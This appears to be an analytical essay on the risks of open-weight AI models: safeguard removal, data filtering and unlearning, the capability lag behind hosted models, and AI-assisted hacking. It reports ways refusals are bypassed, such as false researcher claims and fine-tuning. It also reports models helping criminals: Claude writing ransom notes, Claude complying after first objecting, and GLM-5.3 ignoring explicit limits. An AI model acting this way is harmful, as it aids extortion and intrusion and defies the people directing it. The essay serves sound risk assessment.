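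About a third of the answers gave real help with a weapon or an attack, beyond what a web search would have provided. The models refused outright 57% of the time, and another 15% of the time they warned the user about the danger but supplied the material anyway. They were strictest about explosives, refusing about four in five requests, but they complied with about two in three requests about planning and avoiding detection. They helped with 17% of requests that stated a harmful aim, and with 42% when the user made the same requests but claimed to be a researcher. Users who lie about their purpose can therefore get a good deal of help without removing a model's safeguards.

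The organisation calls these figures lower bounds because the test was easy for the models. The testers sent each request as a single text message, without following up, retrying after a refusal or using a jailbreak. An ordinary user would often rephrase a refused question. This is a sound argument about what a persistent person could extract from these models, but it doesn't make the one-third figure a lower bound on how often AI helps real terrorists, because that figure depends on which requests the testers chose to send.

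Two of the 27 models had been stripped of their safeguards, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests. They raise the overall average slightly, but they also show how much the ordinary models still refused. Among the ordinary models, the hosted ones were not consistently safer than the open-weight ones. The safest were Claude, which Anthropic hosts, and Falcon 3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, with MiniMax, a Chinese model, close behind. An open-weight model can therefore be as safe as the best hosted ones when it is released, but the next person to alter it may not want it to stay safe.

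### Stripped models in circulation

Stokel-Walker counted more than 6,500 models labelled as stripped of safeguards on Hugging Face in July 2026. Casper, in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk from late 2025, put the number at about 7,000, based on searching the site for such labels. Because the figures come from different counts, they don't reliably show whether the number is falling.

The number of models labeled as stripped of safeguards doesn't show how many useful ones exist, because the labels are the uploaders' own descriptions and several entries may be copies of one model in different sizes or formats. Some of the stripping is also incomplete. One uploader reported that a stripped GLM-5.3 still refused 7.5% of harmful requests. But a count of one website also misses models that people share elsewhere or keep private. The total matters less than it seems to, because an operator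 needs only one good copy of one strong model. Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 marketed for cyberattacks in October, but another stripped GLM-5.3 by the same uploader was still there in November.

Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. They quote the Internet Watch Foundation's explanation that criminals prefer these models because they run offline on the user's own device, where there is little chance that anyone will moderate or detect what they produce.

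### Unlearning and ignorance

If refusals are so easy to remove, developers can instead try to make sure the model has no dangerous knowledge to share. They can filter the training data, or they can try unlearning, which trains a finished model to lose, or at least stop using, what it knows about a subject.

To measure how long either safeguard lasts, researchers retrain the model on text about the missing subject and test it as they go. They count the training steps, or the tokens (words or pieces of words), needed before the model performs about as well as one that never had the safeguard. Unlearning has done badly on these tests. Casper estimates that the best methods developers apply after the main training last a few dozen steps, or a couple of hundred at most. This is probably because these methods hide knowledge without destroying it, so a little retraining brings it back.

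O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering by training several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They trained some on all the data. For the others, they first removed documents containing terms connected with biological threats. The strictest version removed about 8% of the main training text. In a more careful version, a small AI model rechecked doubtful documents. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The filtered models showed far less knowledge of the sensitive parts of biology but did as well as the others on tests of unrelated knowledge.

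The team then tried to put the knowledge back. The filtered models remained substantially resistant through as many as 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of retraining on relevant scientific papers, more than ten times what the unlearning methods withstood. Retraining on unrelated encyclopedia articles also quickly undid the unlearning, so a careless operator can restore unlearned knowledge by accident. The same articles gave the filtered models none of the missing knowledge.

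The attack's ten thousand steps of retraining added only about one part in 1,800 to the 550 billion tokens the models were originally trained on. The retraining took around 17 hours on two high-end chips. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone equipped to run a hundred steps could run thousands at little extra cost.

O'Brien and colleagues think the main obstacle to teaching a filtered model dangerous material may be getting the text. The collection they used for their attack has 24,453 documents, and its makers spent more than $200,000 on it and the related tests, even though it contains nothing especially dangerous. A collection that really taught weapon-making would be harder to assemble and would need an expert to choose the contents. If that is right, filtering changes who can misuse a model. A model stripped of its safeguards helps anyone who can download it, whereas a filtered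 one has to be taught by someone who already has the right documents, and that person needs less help. But nobody has measured how good the documents have to be, and O'Brien and colleagues leave that to later research.

Filtering has other limits:

- **Supplied facts.** As already noted, a model can use a fact that someone gives it along with the request. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and attached a passage containing the answer to each, and the filtered models did well on them. Adding a form of unlearning helped, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that both retrained the model and supplied the facts. They observe that if a search tool can find the passage, so can the user, which limits how much the model adds.
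- **Behaviour.** Filtering seems to work for precise knowledge and poorly for attitudes. Models trained without toxic text are not reliably harder to turn toxic, probably because insulting someone or agreeing to a bad request takes no special learning.
- **Hacking.** Attackers and defenders of computer systems need much of the same knowledge, and a model that can't recognise a security hole can't repair one. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can work here at all.

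The last of these is a serious gap, because Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 over its skill at finding security holes. Results vary even for science. Casper and colleagues cite work that found filtering ineffective in gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. Still, the Singapore Consensus ranks the filtering of training data as currently the hardest safeguard to remove. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) led this statement of research priorities, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries.

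### A dispute about how long ignorance lasts

That ranking came out in July 2026. In October, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues challenged the main evidence for it in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026), using O'Brien and colleagues' own models. They changed the weights in a way that took little compute and left a model's answers the same but affected how fast it learned. They then briefly retrained the models on biology questions, with and without the change.

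Without the change, the filtered model got 58.5% of its training questions right after 293 steps, and the unfiltered one got 68.9%. With it, the filtered model reached 69.3%, which eliminated its disadvantage. The opposite change made the unfiltered model slower to retrain than the filtered one had been, although nobody had removed any knowledge from it. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance once an attacker accounts for this effect.

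The experiment is too small to support that conclusion. It consists of three runs per model and stops after 293 steps, compared with 10,000 in the original study. It also tested the models on questions kept out of the retraining, which measure recovered knowledge better than questions a model has just practised on. On these, the altered filtered model still scored lower than the unfiltered one (54% against 60%), though with three runs per model a difference of that size could easily be luck.

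The paper also proves a stronger theoretical result, that a model can contain no information about a subject and still learn it in a single step, because the speed of learning also depends on how the weights are arranged. The example is artificial, and real models may not behave like it. But the result means that a developer can't infer from a clean training set that relearning will be slow. If a model relearns slowly in a test, that may only be because the testers used a slow method.

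Two other recent studies suggest that relearning can at least be made harder. One of them, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), covers AI models that work with proteins instead of words. It reports that retraining on the virus proteins that had been filtered out restored almost all of the lost ability, but that larger models needed more computing power to recover it. This is mildly good news for filtering, because larger models are the greater concern.

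*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) went further than leaving the subject out. While training a model with 1 billion weights, Glarou and Jaggi repeatedly pushed it away from medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for something dangerous. To catch up with an unfiltered model on medical text, it needed more than 20 times as much retraining text as a model that had only been filtered. Rosati and colleagues' objection applies here too, because Glarou and Jaggi measured the factor of 20 with the retraining method they used, and a better method might shrink it. If the factor holds for large models and dangerous subjects, it would matter most where text is scarce, because an operator with a few thousand relevant documents can train for longer but can't easily find 20 times as many.

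### Hosted models can fail too

The safeguards on hosted models can also be bypassed. People jailbreak these models, and falsely claiming to be a researcher works on them too. Many developers also sell fine-tuning services, which let customers retrain a hosted model without having its weights. In 2023, researchers led by Xiangyu Qi used such a service to remove a commercial model's safety behaviour for a few dollars. Developers now screen the training data that customers upload, but Hossain and colleagues cite several studies in which attackers got past the screening by disguising harmful data. Sirisha Rambhatla, one of the Waterloo researchers, said that the weaknesses her team found may not be unique to open models.

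The developer of a hosted model, however, can still add defences after release. It can refuse a customer's data, mix safety examples into the retraining, and test and repair the retrained model before anyone uses it. It can also require customers to identify themselves, and close the service if attacks keep succeeding. Hossain and colleagues point out that an open-weight developer can use only the defences built into the model before release.

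In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. According to Casper and colleagues, people were downloading OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b more than 3 million times a month, and if a similar fault had turned up in that model, OpenAI could have published a better version but could not have withdrawn the faulty one.

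Filtering may suit hosted models better than downloadable ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could train a model without dangerous knowledge and keep that knowledge in a separate database that the model could consult only when working for a trusted user, such as a vaccine laboratory. The model's ability to use supplied facts, a weakness in a downloaded model, would then let the developer decide who gets the help.

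Open weights help safety research because outsiders can examine a model's safeguards directly. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered models, so Rosati and colleagues could examine them for a weakness within about a year. With a hosted model, outsiders have to rely much more on what the developer reports.

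## How long before anyone can run what only the leading companies can run today?

An operator can remove a downloaded model's refusals, so safeguards protect the public from a dangerous capability mainly while only hosted models have it. Most estimates from 2026 put that period at four to seven months. The full range is two to eight months, and much of the disagreement comes from how people measure it.

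### How to measure a lag

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time between its release and that of the first hosted model that scored at least as well on the same test. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337 on an index designed for comparing models over time. Its weights came out on 4 November 2026, 64 days after the release of Claude Fable 5.1, the first hosted model to reach that level. By 3 December nobody had published the weights of a better model, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December.

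This calculation shows how long ago the leading models reached the level that open-weight models have already matched. It can't predict when open-weight models will match Claude Fable 5.2, which led the index on 3 December with a score of 368.

The research group Epoch AI measures the gap between open-weight models and the frontier in a way that allows for measurement error. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the frontier was not significantly better. An open-weight model counted as having caught up if it scored higher than the frontier in at least 5% of simulated repeats of the scoring. The average gap was four months. When Epoch AI required a higher score outright, the average on the same data rose to six months.

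### Why the estimates differ

DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model from April 2026, was two, five or eight months behind, depending on the tests. On the tests its developer chose to publish, it was about level with hosted models two months old. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) committed to its tests in advance and included some that are not public. It found the model about level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only hacking, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and found DeepSeek V4 Pro comparable on short tasks to a hosted model released five months earlier.

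CAISI combines its tests as if the models were students sitting an exam. Each model *i* has an ability θ*ᵢ*, each task *j* has a difficulty δ*ⱼ*, and the chance of success depends on the difference:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*))

CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, the best hosted model in the comparison, scored 1,260. That 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, DeepSeek V4 Pro should succeed about 7% of the time.

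The two institutes agree more closely about GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found its overall abilities comparable to those of GPT-5.2, then six months old, and its hacking skills comparable to those of Claude Opus 4.6, then four months old. AISI also found it comparable to Opus 4.6 on 70 short hacking tasks. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months old. AISI gives the simulated attacks less weight because it has few of them and because a model may stall for lack of long-term planning rather than hacking skill. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months.

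The newest estimate for hacking, from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026), places GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best hosted models. Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so this doesn't mean the lag has grown since July. In September, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by itself, five months after Anthropic had announced the first model able to do so. An open-weight model can acquire a dangerous skill before it matches the hosted model's overall score.

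| Source | Published | Open-weight model | What the test covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best on each day | General ability | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
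| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 2 months at release, 3 by December |

Some errors make the lag look too short. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones, and that leading companies don't always release their best models. The lag can also look too long because AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, whereas a determined operator would.

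### What carries capability from hosted to open models

Cornelißen has asked how Chinese laboratories "keep doing this" when American companies have so many more resources. This is partly because laboratories publish methods, which competitors can use without paying for the failed experiments behind them. For example, Moonshot published experiments with a new way of connecting a model's layers, which gave the same performance for 20% less training computation, and used the design in Kimi K3.

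Training also takes less computation as such savings add up, so a company that arrives later doesn't need as much as the leader used. Epoch AI estimates that the original GPT-4 of March 2023 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ calculations to train, and that Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴, little more than a quarter as many. Kimi K2.5 scores 148 on Epoch AI's index, while GPT-4 scores 126.

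Distillation means training a model on another model's answers. A company sends another developer's hosted model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This gives it some of the benefit of the other developer's training while it pays only for the answers. Anthropic and the White House accuse Chinese companies of doing this without permission.

A White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 argued that distilled models look comparable to the original on selected tests but lack its full performance. A day later, Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, reported a counterexample. GLM-5.1, an open-weight model that Z.ai allegedly distilled from Claude Opus 4.6, beat Opus 4.6 on a set of ten security tests. In each test, the model had to find and exploit a flaw that Lebovic's team had discovered and that was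 not public knowledge, so Z.ai could hardly have trained it on the answers. Ten tests are a small sample, but if the allegation is true, a model can outperform the one it was distilled from.

Distillation may still transfer some skills badly, which the news site The Decoder offers as a possible explanation for Kimi K3's poor results at writing exploits. A hosted model's filters might block answers about exploits, so a company that trains its own model on those answers would get few about exploits. If so, the filters also slow the spread of the skills they cover.

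### What a $1,000 task costs two years later

Once a capability is available, its price affects how many people use it and how often. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 the cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost about $77 after one year and $6 after two. For comparison, Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, puts the cost of one working attack on the Firefox browser with GLM-5.3 at roughly $1,000.

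The example assumes that the trend lasts two more years, that the task gets cheaper as fast as exam questions and chess have, and that the operator always switches to the cheapest model that can do the job. The last assumption is doubtful for a malicious operator, because the cheapest model may be a hosted one with safeguards. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) report that a 75% score on a PhD-level science test cost 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3 in January 2025 and 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later. Both models are hosted. The questions also became more than 700 times cheaper, while the average rate would have made them about 47 times cheaper in 18 months.

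The economist Alex Tabarrok uses these figures to argue, in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026), that open models are less of a threat than they appear, because frontier models are also rapidly getting cheaper to run at any given level of performance. This is a good argument about competition between companies, but cheaper frontier models do little to reduce the danger from an operator who picks an open-weight model because nobody can watch what they do with it or refuse them service.

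Open-weight models are already cheap enough for a single operator to use. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, compared with $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which are both open-weight.

### The hardware that the largest models need

Those prices are for models that run on a company's servers. An operator who wants privacy needs their own machine, and the largest open-weight models don't fit on one that a private person is likely to own. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). At one byte per weight, it takes up 2.8 terabytes. Compressed to half a byte per weight, it takes up 1.4 terabytes, nearly three times the memory of the largest desktop Apple was selling in September,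 and it needs more memory to run. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre chips in the cloud.

Anyone with a few thousand dollars can rent such chips, but renting leaves a payment record, and the rental company can close the account. Running many copies at once, as the leading companies do, costs many times more. Hardware costs therefore keep many individuals from running AI the way the leading companies do, but they don't stop a small group with some money.

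Smaller models take longer to catch up. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. An operator who uses a home computer may therefore have to wait a year, about twice as long as one who rents more powerful hardware. The wait is shorter for some tasks. In Lebovic's tests, a small Qwen model that can run on a laptop in compressed form beat Opus 4.6 in some scenarios, although Lebovic warns that it can't replace Opus in general.

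### Do equal scores mean equal usefulness?

Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind at release on Raschka's index. But UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it was much less capable than the best models at cyberattacks. Given 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser, it never produced an exploit that let an attacker run any code they liked, while the best hosted models did so for 20 on average. In the 32-step network attack, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. However, it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, which may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

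In programming, the gap is also wider on a private test than on a public one. CAISI ran a public test on which GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Opus 4.6 scored 79%. On a private test that CAISI wrote, which involves translating programs into another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks that Kimi K3 also does better on benchmarks than in practice, and puts it at least four months behind the frontier and more probably six.

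People who use these models for work are more impressed. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1, the open-weight model that drew wide attention in January 2025, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that earn Anthropic its revenue. Cornelißen regularly heard from AI researchers who were still using GLM-5.2 weeks after its release.

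Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) expresses the lag as a difference in the length of task a model can handle, measured by how long the task would take a person. Mozilla, which favours open models, estimates that they are 4.4 months behind hosted models. The length of task that hosted models complete with a 50% success rate doubles about every 5.5 months, so they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can (2^(4.4/5.5)). If progress speeds up, a lag of the same number of months will mean a larger difference in ability.

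A malicious operator with one particular crime in mind needs a model that is good enough for that crime, not the best model available. The operator can make up for some of the model's weakness with patience and repeated attempts.

### Permanent release and the time to prepare

Because nobody can recall published weights, the best model that anyone can download never gets worse. If every developer stopped publishing weights tomorrow, the lag would grow by a day each day, but nobody would lose a model they already had. A released model can become more dangerous with age, because operators can run old weights on cheaper hardware, retrain them and connect them to better agent software. A developer who tests a model before release can't foresee all of these changes.

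AISI therefore treats the lag as preparation time. People who defend computer systems can use the best hosted models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers can download anything similar. Developers can give them more time by granting them access before the public. But an organisation that needs a year to replace an old system will still be running it when a five-month lag ends, even if it learned of the flaw on the first day.

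## What damage can one operator do to computer systems?

Since August 2026 anyone has been able to download a model that builds working attacks on web browsers by itself. Several groups of testers have confirmed this ability in isolated test environments. People working alone or almost alone have also used AI to rob and blackmail dozens of organisations. But in the best-documented cases they used hosted models, and the effect of open-weight models on crime is still hard to see.

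### The stages of a break-in

A break-in usually starts with a stolen password or a flaw in a program. If it starts with a flaw, someone has to find the flaw and write an exploit. The attacker then has to reach a machine that runs the program, get from there to the machines that hold something valuable, avoid notice, and turn the access into money or damage. Few people can do all of this, so criminals trade with each other. Saxe describes a black market in which some people sell access to networks they have already entered and others sell stolen passwords or malicious software. In his view, no single task holds this market back, and AI agents could change it most by helping with many tasks at once. A lone operator with such an agent needs fewer partners, so fewer people know enough to expose the operator.

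Security researchers call a flaw a "zero-day" if the program's maker doesn't know about it, because the maker has had no days to fix it. After the maker releases a fix, the flaw still endangers everyone who hasn't installed it.

### Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3

Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In September, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic compared it with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April but kept from the public because of its hacking skills. In one test, according to Vonk's summary, the models had to exploit known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code, and only complete exploits counted. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%). Two equally good models would often differ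 by that much by chance.

In a second test, models tried to take full control of various open-source programs. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% of cases and Mythos Preview in 6%. Both rates are low, but GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released only two months earlier, scored zero, as did Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic's staff also used the model informally. One researcher had GLM-5.3 work for a day on a copy of a popular browser, giving it less than an hour of attention. It found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that reads files from a visitor's computer. In another session, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash turned a known Chrome flaw into a working attack. This took eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of human attention, and would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. The human contribution was greater than the time spent, because these people do this for a living and can recognize a promising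 target. A beginner might spend far longer, or fail without knowing why.

GLM-5.3 refuses outright requests to attack a critical system. Anthropic's researchers got past such refusals 64 to 100% of the time with three simple methods, each tried 50 times in a simulated world. Fasano and colleagues report that these methods failed against Claude with its safeguards on. But Vonk points out that two of the three can't be used against Claude, because its customers don't have the necessary access to the model. The comparison therefore measures the advantage of keeping a model on the developer's own servers as well as the quality of Anthropic's safety training.

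Anthropic has money at stake. It sells access to models whose weights it keeps private, GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor, and Anthropic's analysis ends by asking governments to test that model's successors. Vonk thinks the concern can be both genuine and convenient. Other organisations have also tested the model, so readers don't have to rely on Anthropic alone.

### What other testers found

CAISI published its assessment twelve days before Anthropic's. Vonk quotes its description of GLM-5.3 as "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date", but CAISI also put the model about four months behind the best American ones. Its figures look much worse for GLM-5.3 than Anthropic's do:

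| Tester | Task | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Complete exploits for known browser flaws, per attempt | 12% | Mythos Preview, 14% |
| Anthropic | Full control of open-source programs | 4% | Mythos Preview, 6% |
| CAISI | The same browser test, best of three attempts, with partial credit | 61.1% | Best American score, 100% |
| CAISI | ExploitGym, another test of writing exploits | 9.4% | Best American score, 44.4% |
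| Z.ai | Finding and confirming flaws | 84.5% | Mythos 5, 83.8% |
| Z.ai | The same browser test, by its own count | 54.4% | Mythos 5, 78.0% |
| Irregular | Simulated attacks in many stages, completed at least once | 3 of 13 | GPT-6 Astra, 9 of 10 on a different set |

Much of the disagreement between Anthropic and CAISI comes from how they count. Suppose a model has a 12% chance of success on each independent attempt. Its chance of at least one success in three attempts is 1 − 0.88³, or about 32%, although the model is no better. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model tends to succeed repeatedly on the easy flaws and never on the hard ones, so the true increase is smaller. Partial credit probably accounts for most of the rest of the gap to 61%.

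Anthropic and CAISI also compared GLM-5.3 with different models. Anthropic used one from April, and CAISI used the best one available in September. GLM-5.3 came out in August and roughly matched the April model, so it was about four months behind, which is also what CAISI found.

Z.ai's own figures, which Baptista and Chen reported, suggest that GLM-5.3 was as good as Claude Mythos 5 at finding flaws but clearly worse at turning them into attacks. In a timed test, GLM-5.3 completed 105 attack-writing tasks in two hours and 130 in six, while Mythos 5 completed 181 and 247. The extra four hours gained GLM-5.3 only 25 tasks, compared with 66 for Mythos 5, so more time doesn't fully make up for a weaker model.

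The lag may matter less to someone planning a crime than the table suggests. Anthropic and CAISI tested the American models with their safeguards switched off, a form ordinary customers can't get. A criminal has to choose between a better model that blocks many requests and keeps records, and a somewhat worse one that does neither.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, tested more than single exploits. It built 13 scenarios from real incidents, and in each one the model had to choose a route into a simulated network, carry out steps that depended on one another and recover when something failed. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model completed three of the scenarios at least once, Irregular's best result for any open-weight model. It moved between machines, coordinated several of them and repaired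 its own scripts. The result for GPT-6 Astra comes from AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), and it allows only a rough comparison because the scenarios weren't identical.

GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's tasks, though Irregular used the version Z.ai published, with its trained refusals in place. An attack on a test network can look the same to the model as an attack on a real one. So an operator may not need to remove the model's refusals to use it for hacking, unlike for requests that are openly about killing people.

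Irregular also found a reason to distrust some of the scores. In a separate test, it planted flaws in open-source programs and asked the model to find them. Code that GLM-5.3 had memorized in training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that has memorized the original code can identify what the tester changed, but this doesn't help it find a real zero-day, because the memorized version contains the flaw too. Irregular has seen hosted models use memorized code in the same way, so the problem may distort the absolute scores more than the comparison with them. GLM-5.3 also repeatedly reproduced memorized code when Irregular had explicitly forbidden it, so an operator who tells it to attack one target and leave another alone can't be sure that it will comply.

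Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, has also replaced GLM-5.3 as the most worrying open-weight model. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models performed about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, though neither completed the hardest network. Mythos 5 dates from June, so the lag of open-weight models has stayed about the same, but the models that people can download are now much more capable.

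### Attacks in the patch gap

Firefox is an open-source browser, so anyone can read its code. Its maker, Mozilla, publishes fixes in the code some time before users receive them in an update, an interval security researchers call the "patch gap". During this gap, a skilled person can study a fix, work out what was wrong and attack people still running the old version. Few attackers used to do this, because it took expertise and had to be done quickly.

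In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could do the work instead. With colleagues at Epoch AI, they tried to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. They gave the model up to 48 hours for each Firefox version and only information that was public when that version came out. GLM-5.3 had to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking anything.

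The model succeeded against all six versions of Firefox that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. The model diagnosed crashes and switched approaches when one didn't work. When Firefox's protections stopped it from reading the file, it added more stages to the attack.

The $1,000 excludes preparation. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, or at least $17,000 per version. Part of that paid for a realistic offline environment and early trials. A criminal who doesn't care about scientific controls could skip some of this, but would still have to pay for their own mistakes before further attacks became cheap.

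The six successes in six attempts are also less independent than they appear, because all the attacks on the most recent versions combined a flaw from the patch gap with the same unpublished flaw. Ament and colleagues reported the unpublished flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, so anyone who tries this attack now needs another flaw to replace it. Anthropic's informal session showed that GLM-5.3 can find new flaws, but nobody knows how reliably it could find one that would work in this attack.

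The same approach failed against Google Chrome, after about another $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues think that better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed, and they named Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were not yet public, as a candidate. Still, the failure is evidence that money and persistence don't get an operator into every system. The failure is also consistent with GLM-5.3-Flash's success against Chrome at Anthropic, because that session used a flaw that was already known.

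*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) uses this experiment to show that a real attacker would need more than the exploit to cause harm. The attacker would also have to put the page online, get people to visit it, find something valuable in the stolen files, sell or use it, and avoid being caught. Firefox now releases an update every week, so an exploit that takes two days to build may be usable for only about five days.

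The researchers also triggered no refusals or safeguards at any of the companies that ran the model for them, including Z.ai. They described the work as a security exercise but otherwise did what a real attacker would do. Those companies could have kept records of the work. An operator who wanted to avoid that could rent a machine to run the full-sized model, which Spheron lists at $82 an hour. If one machine were enough, 48 hours would cost about $3,900.

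Keeping source code secret offers only limited protection. Ament and colleagues note that Anthropic has shown Mythos Preview working out repairs from compiled Windows programs, whose source code Microsoft doesn't publish. They haven't tested whether an open-weight model can do the same.

### Criminals who worked with little help

In a threat report of August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal who used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations. The victims included hospitals, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The criminal threatened to publish the data and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. Claude broke into networks, chose which files to take, used the victims' finances to decide how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. Anthropic closed the accounts. It did not report what the victims paid, so the actual loss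 is unknown.

The same report described someone who sold ransomware, which is software that locks a victim's files until they pay, to other criminals for $400 to $1,200. The seller apparently could not have written it without Claude, and the buyers also lacked the skill to write it themselves.

Amazon reported in February 2026 that a Russian-speaking criminal, or a small group, had broken into more than 600 firewalls, the devices meant to keep intruders out of a network, in over 55 countries in less than six weeks. Amazon judged that the attacker had limited skills of their own and found that they relied on several commercial AI services. The attacker got in through weak passwords on devices that their owners had left open to the internet, without using any new flaw or advanced exploit. They gave up on networks that were properly defended.

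The same month, Bloomberg reported findings by Gambit Security that an unknown person had used Claude to attack Mexican government agencies for about a month. Gambit said the attacker stole 150 gigabytes of data, including tax and voter records. Claude objected at first and then complied, and the attacker also turned to ChatGPT. Some of the agencies said they had found no sign of a break-in, so the size of the theft is uncertain.

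All of these people used hosted models. Criminals may prefer them, since hosted models were much better for most of this period. Cases involving hosted models may also be easier to discover. Anthropic found its cases by searching its own records, and nobody keeps such records for a model on a private machine. Saxe argued in June that this risk of discovery had limited attackers' use of AI agents, and that GLM-5.2 had freed them from it. If he is right, the crimes that matter most for open-weight models are the least likely to appear in threat reports.

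Investigators of an AI-assisted attack often can't tell which model was used. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) describes a break-in at a European government body in which the attacker obtained scrambled passwords and the secrets behind its two-step logins within two hours. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, concluded that an AI agent was probably involved, because the attacker's commands labelled their output in a way that suits a machine reader. Unit 42 identified neither the model nor the attacker, who may have been one person, a gang or one of the state-backed groups that also use AI.

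According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), the AI-written exploits found in real attacks by June 2026 weren't very good, and criminals' skill lagged behind their interest. But that was before GLM-5.3, and the Amazon case suggests that poor exploits may not hold a criminal back much, since the attacker there got into hundreds of networks without using exploits.

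### Black October

In the third week of October 2026, so many serious flaws became public that people began to call it "Black October". The best-known were two in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of the world's websites, according to Palmer's *The Unwanted Cybersecurity Awareness Month Gift* (2026). They let an attacker run programs on a server, and the PHP developers rated them 9.2 out of 10 for severity. GitLab, a service where programmers store and share code, fixed a flaw with the maximum rating of 10. It had been present in 12 years of releases, according to The Hacker News' *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE* (2026).

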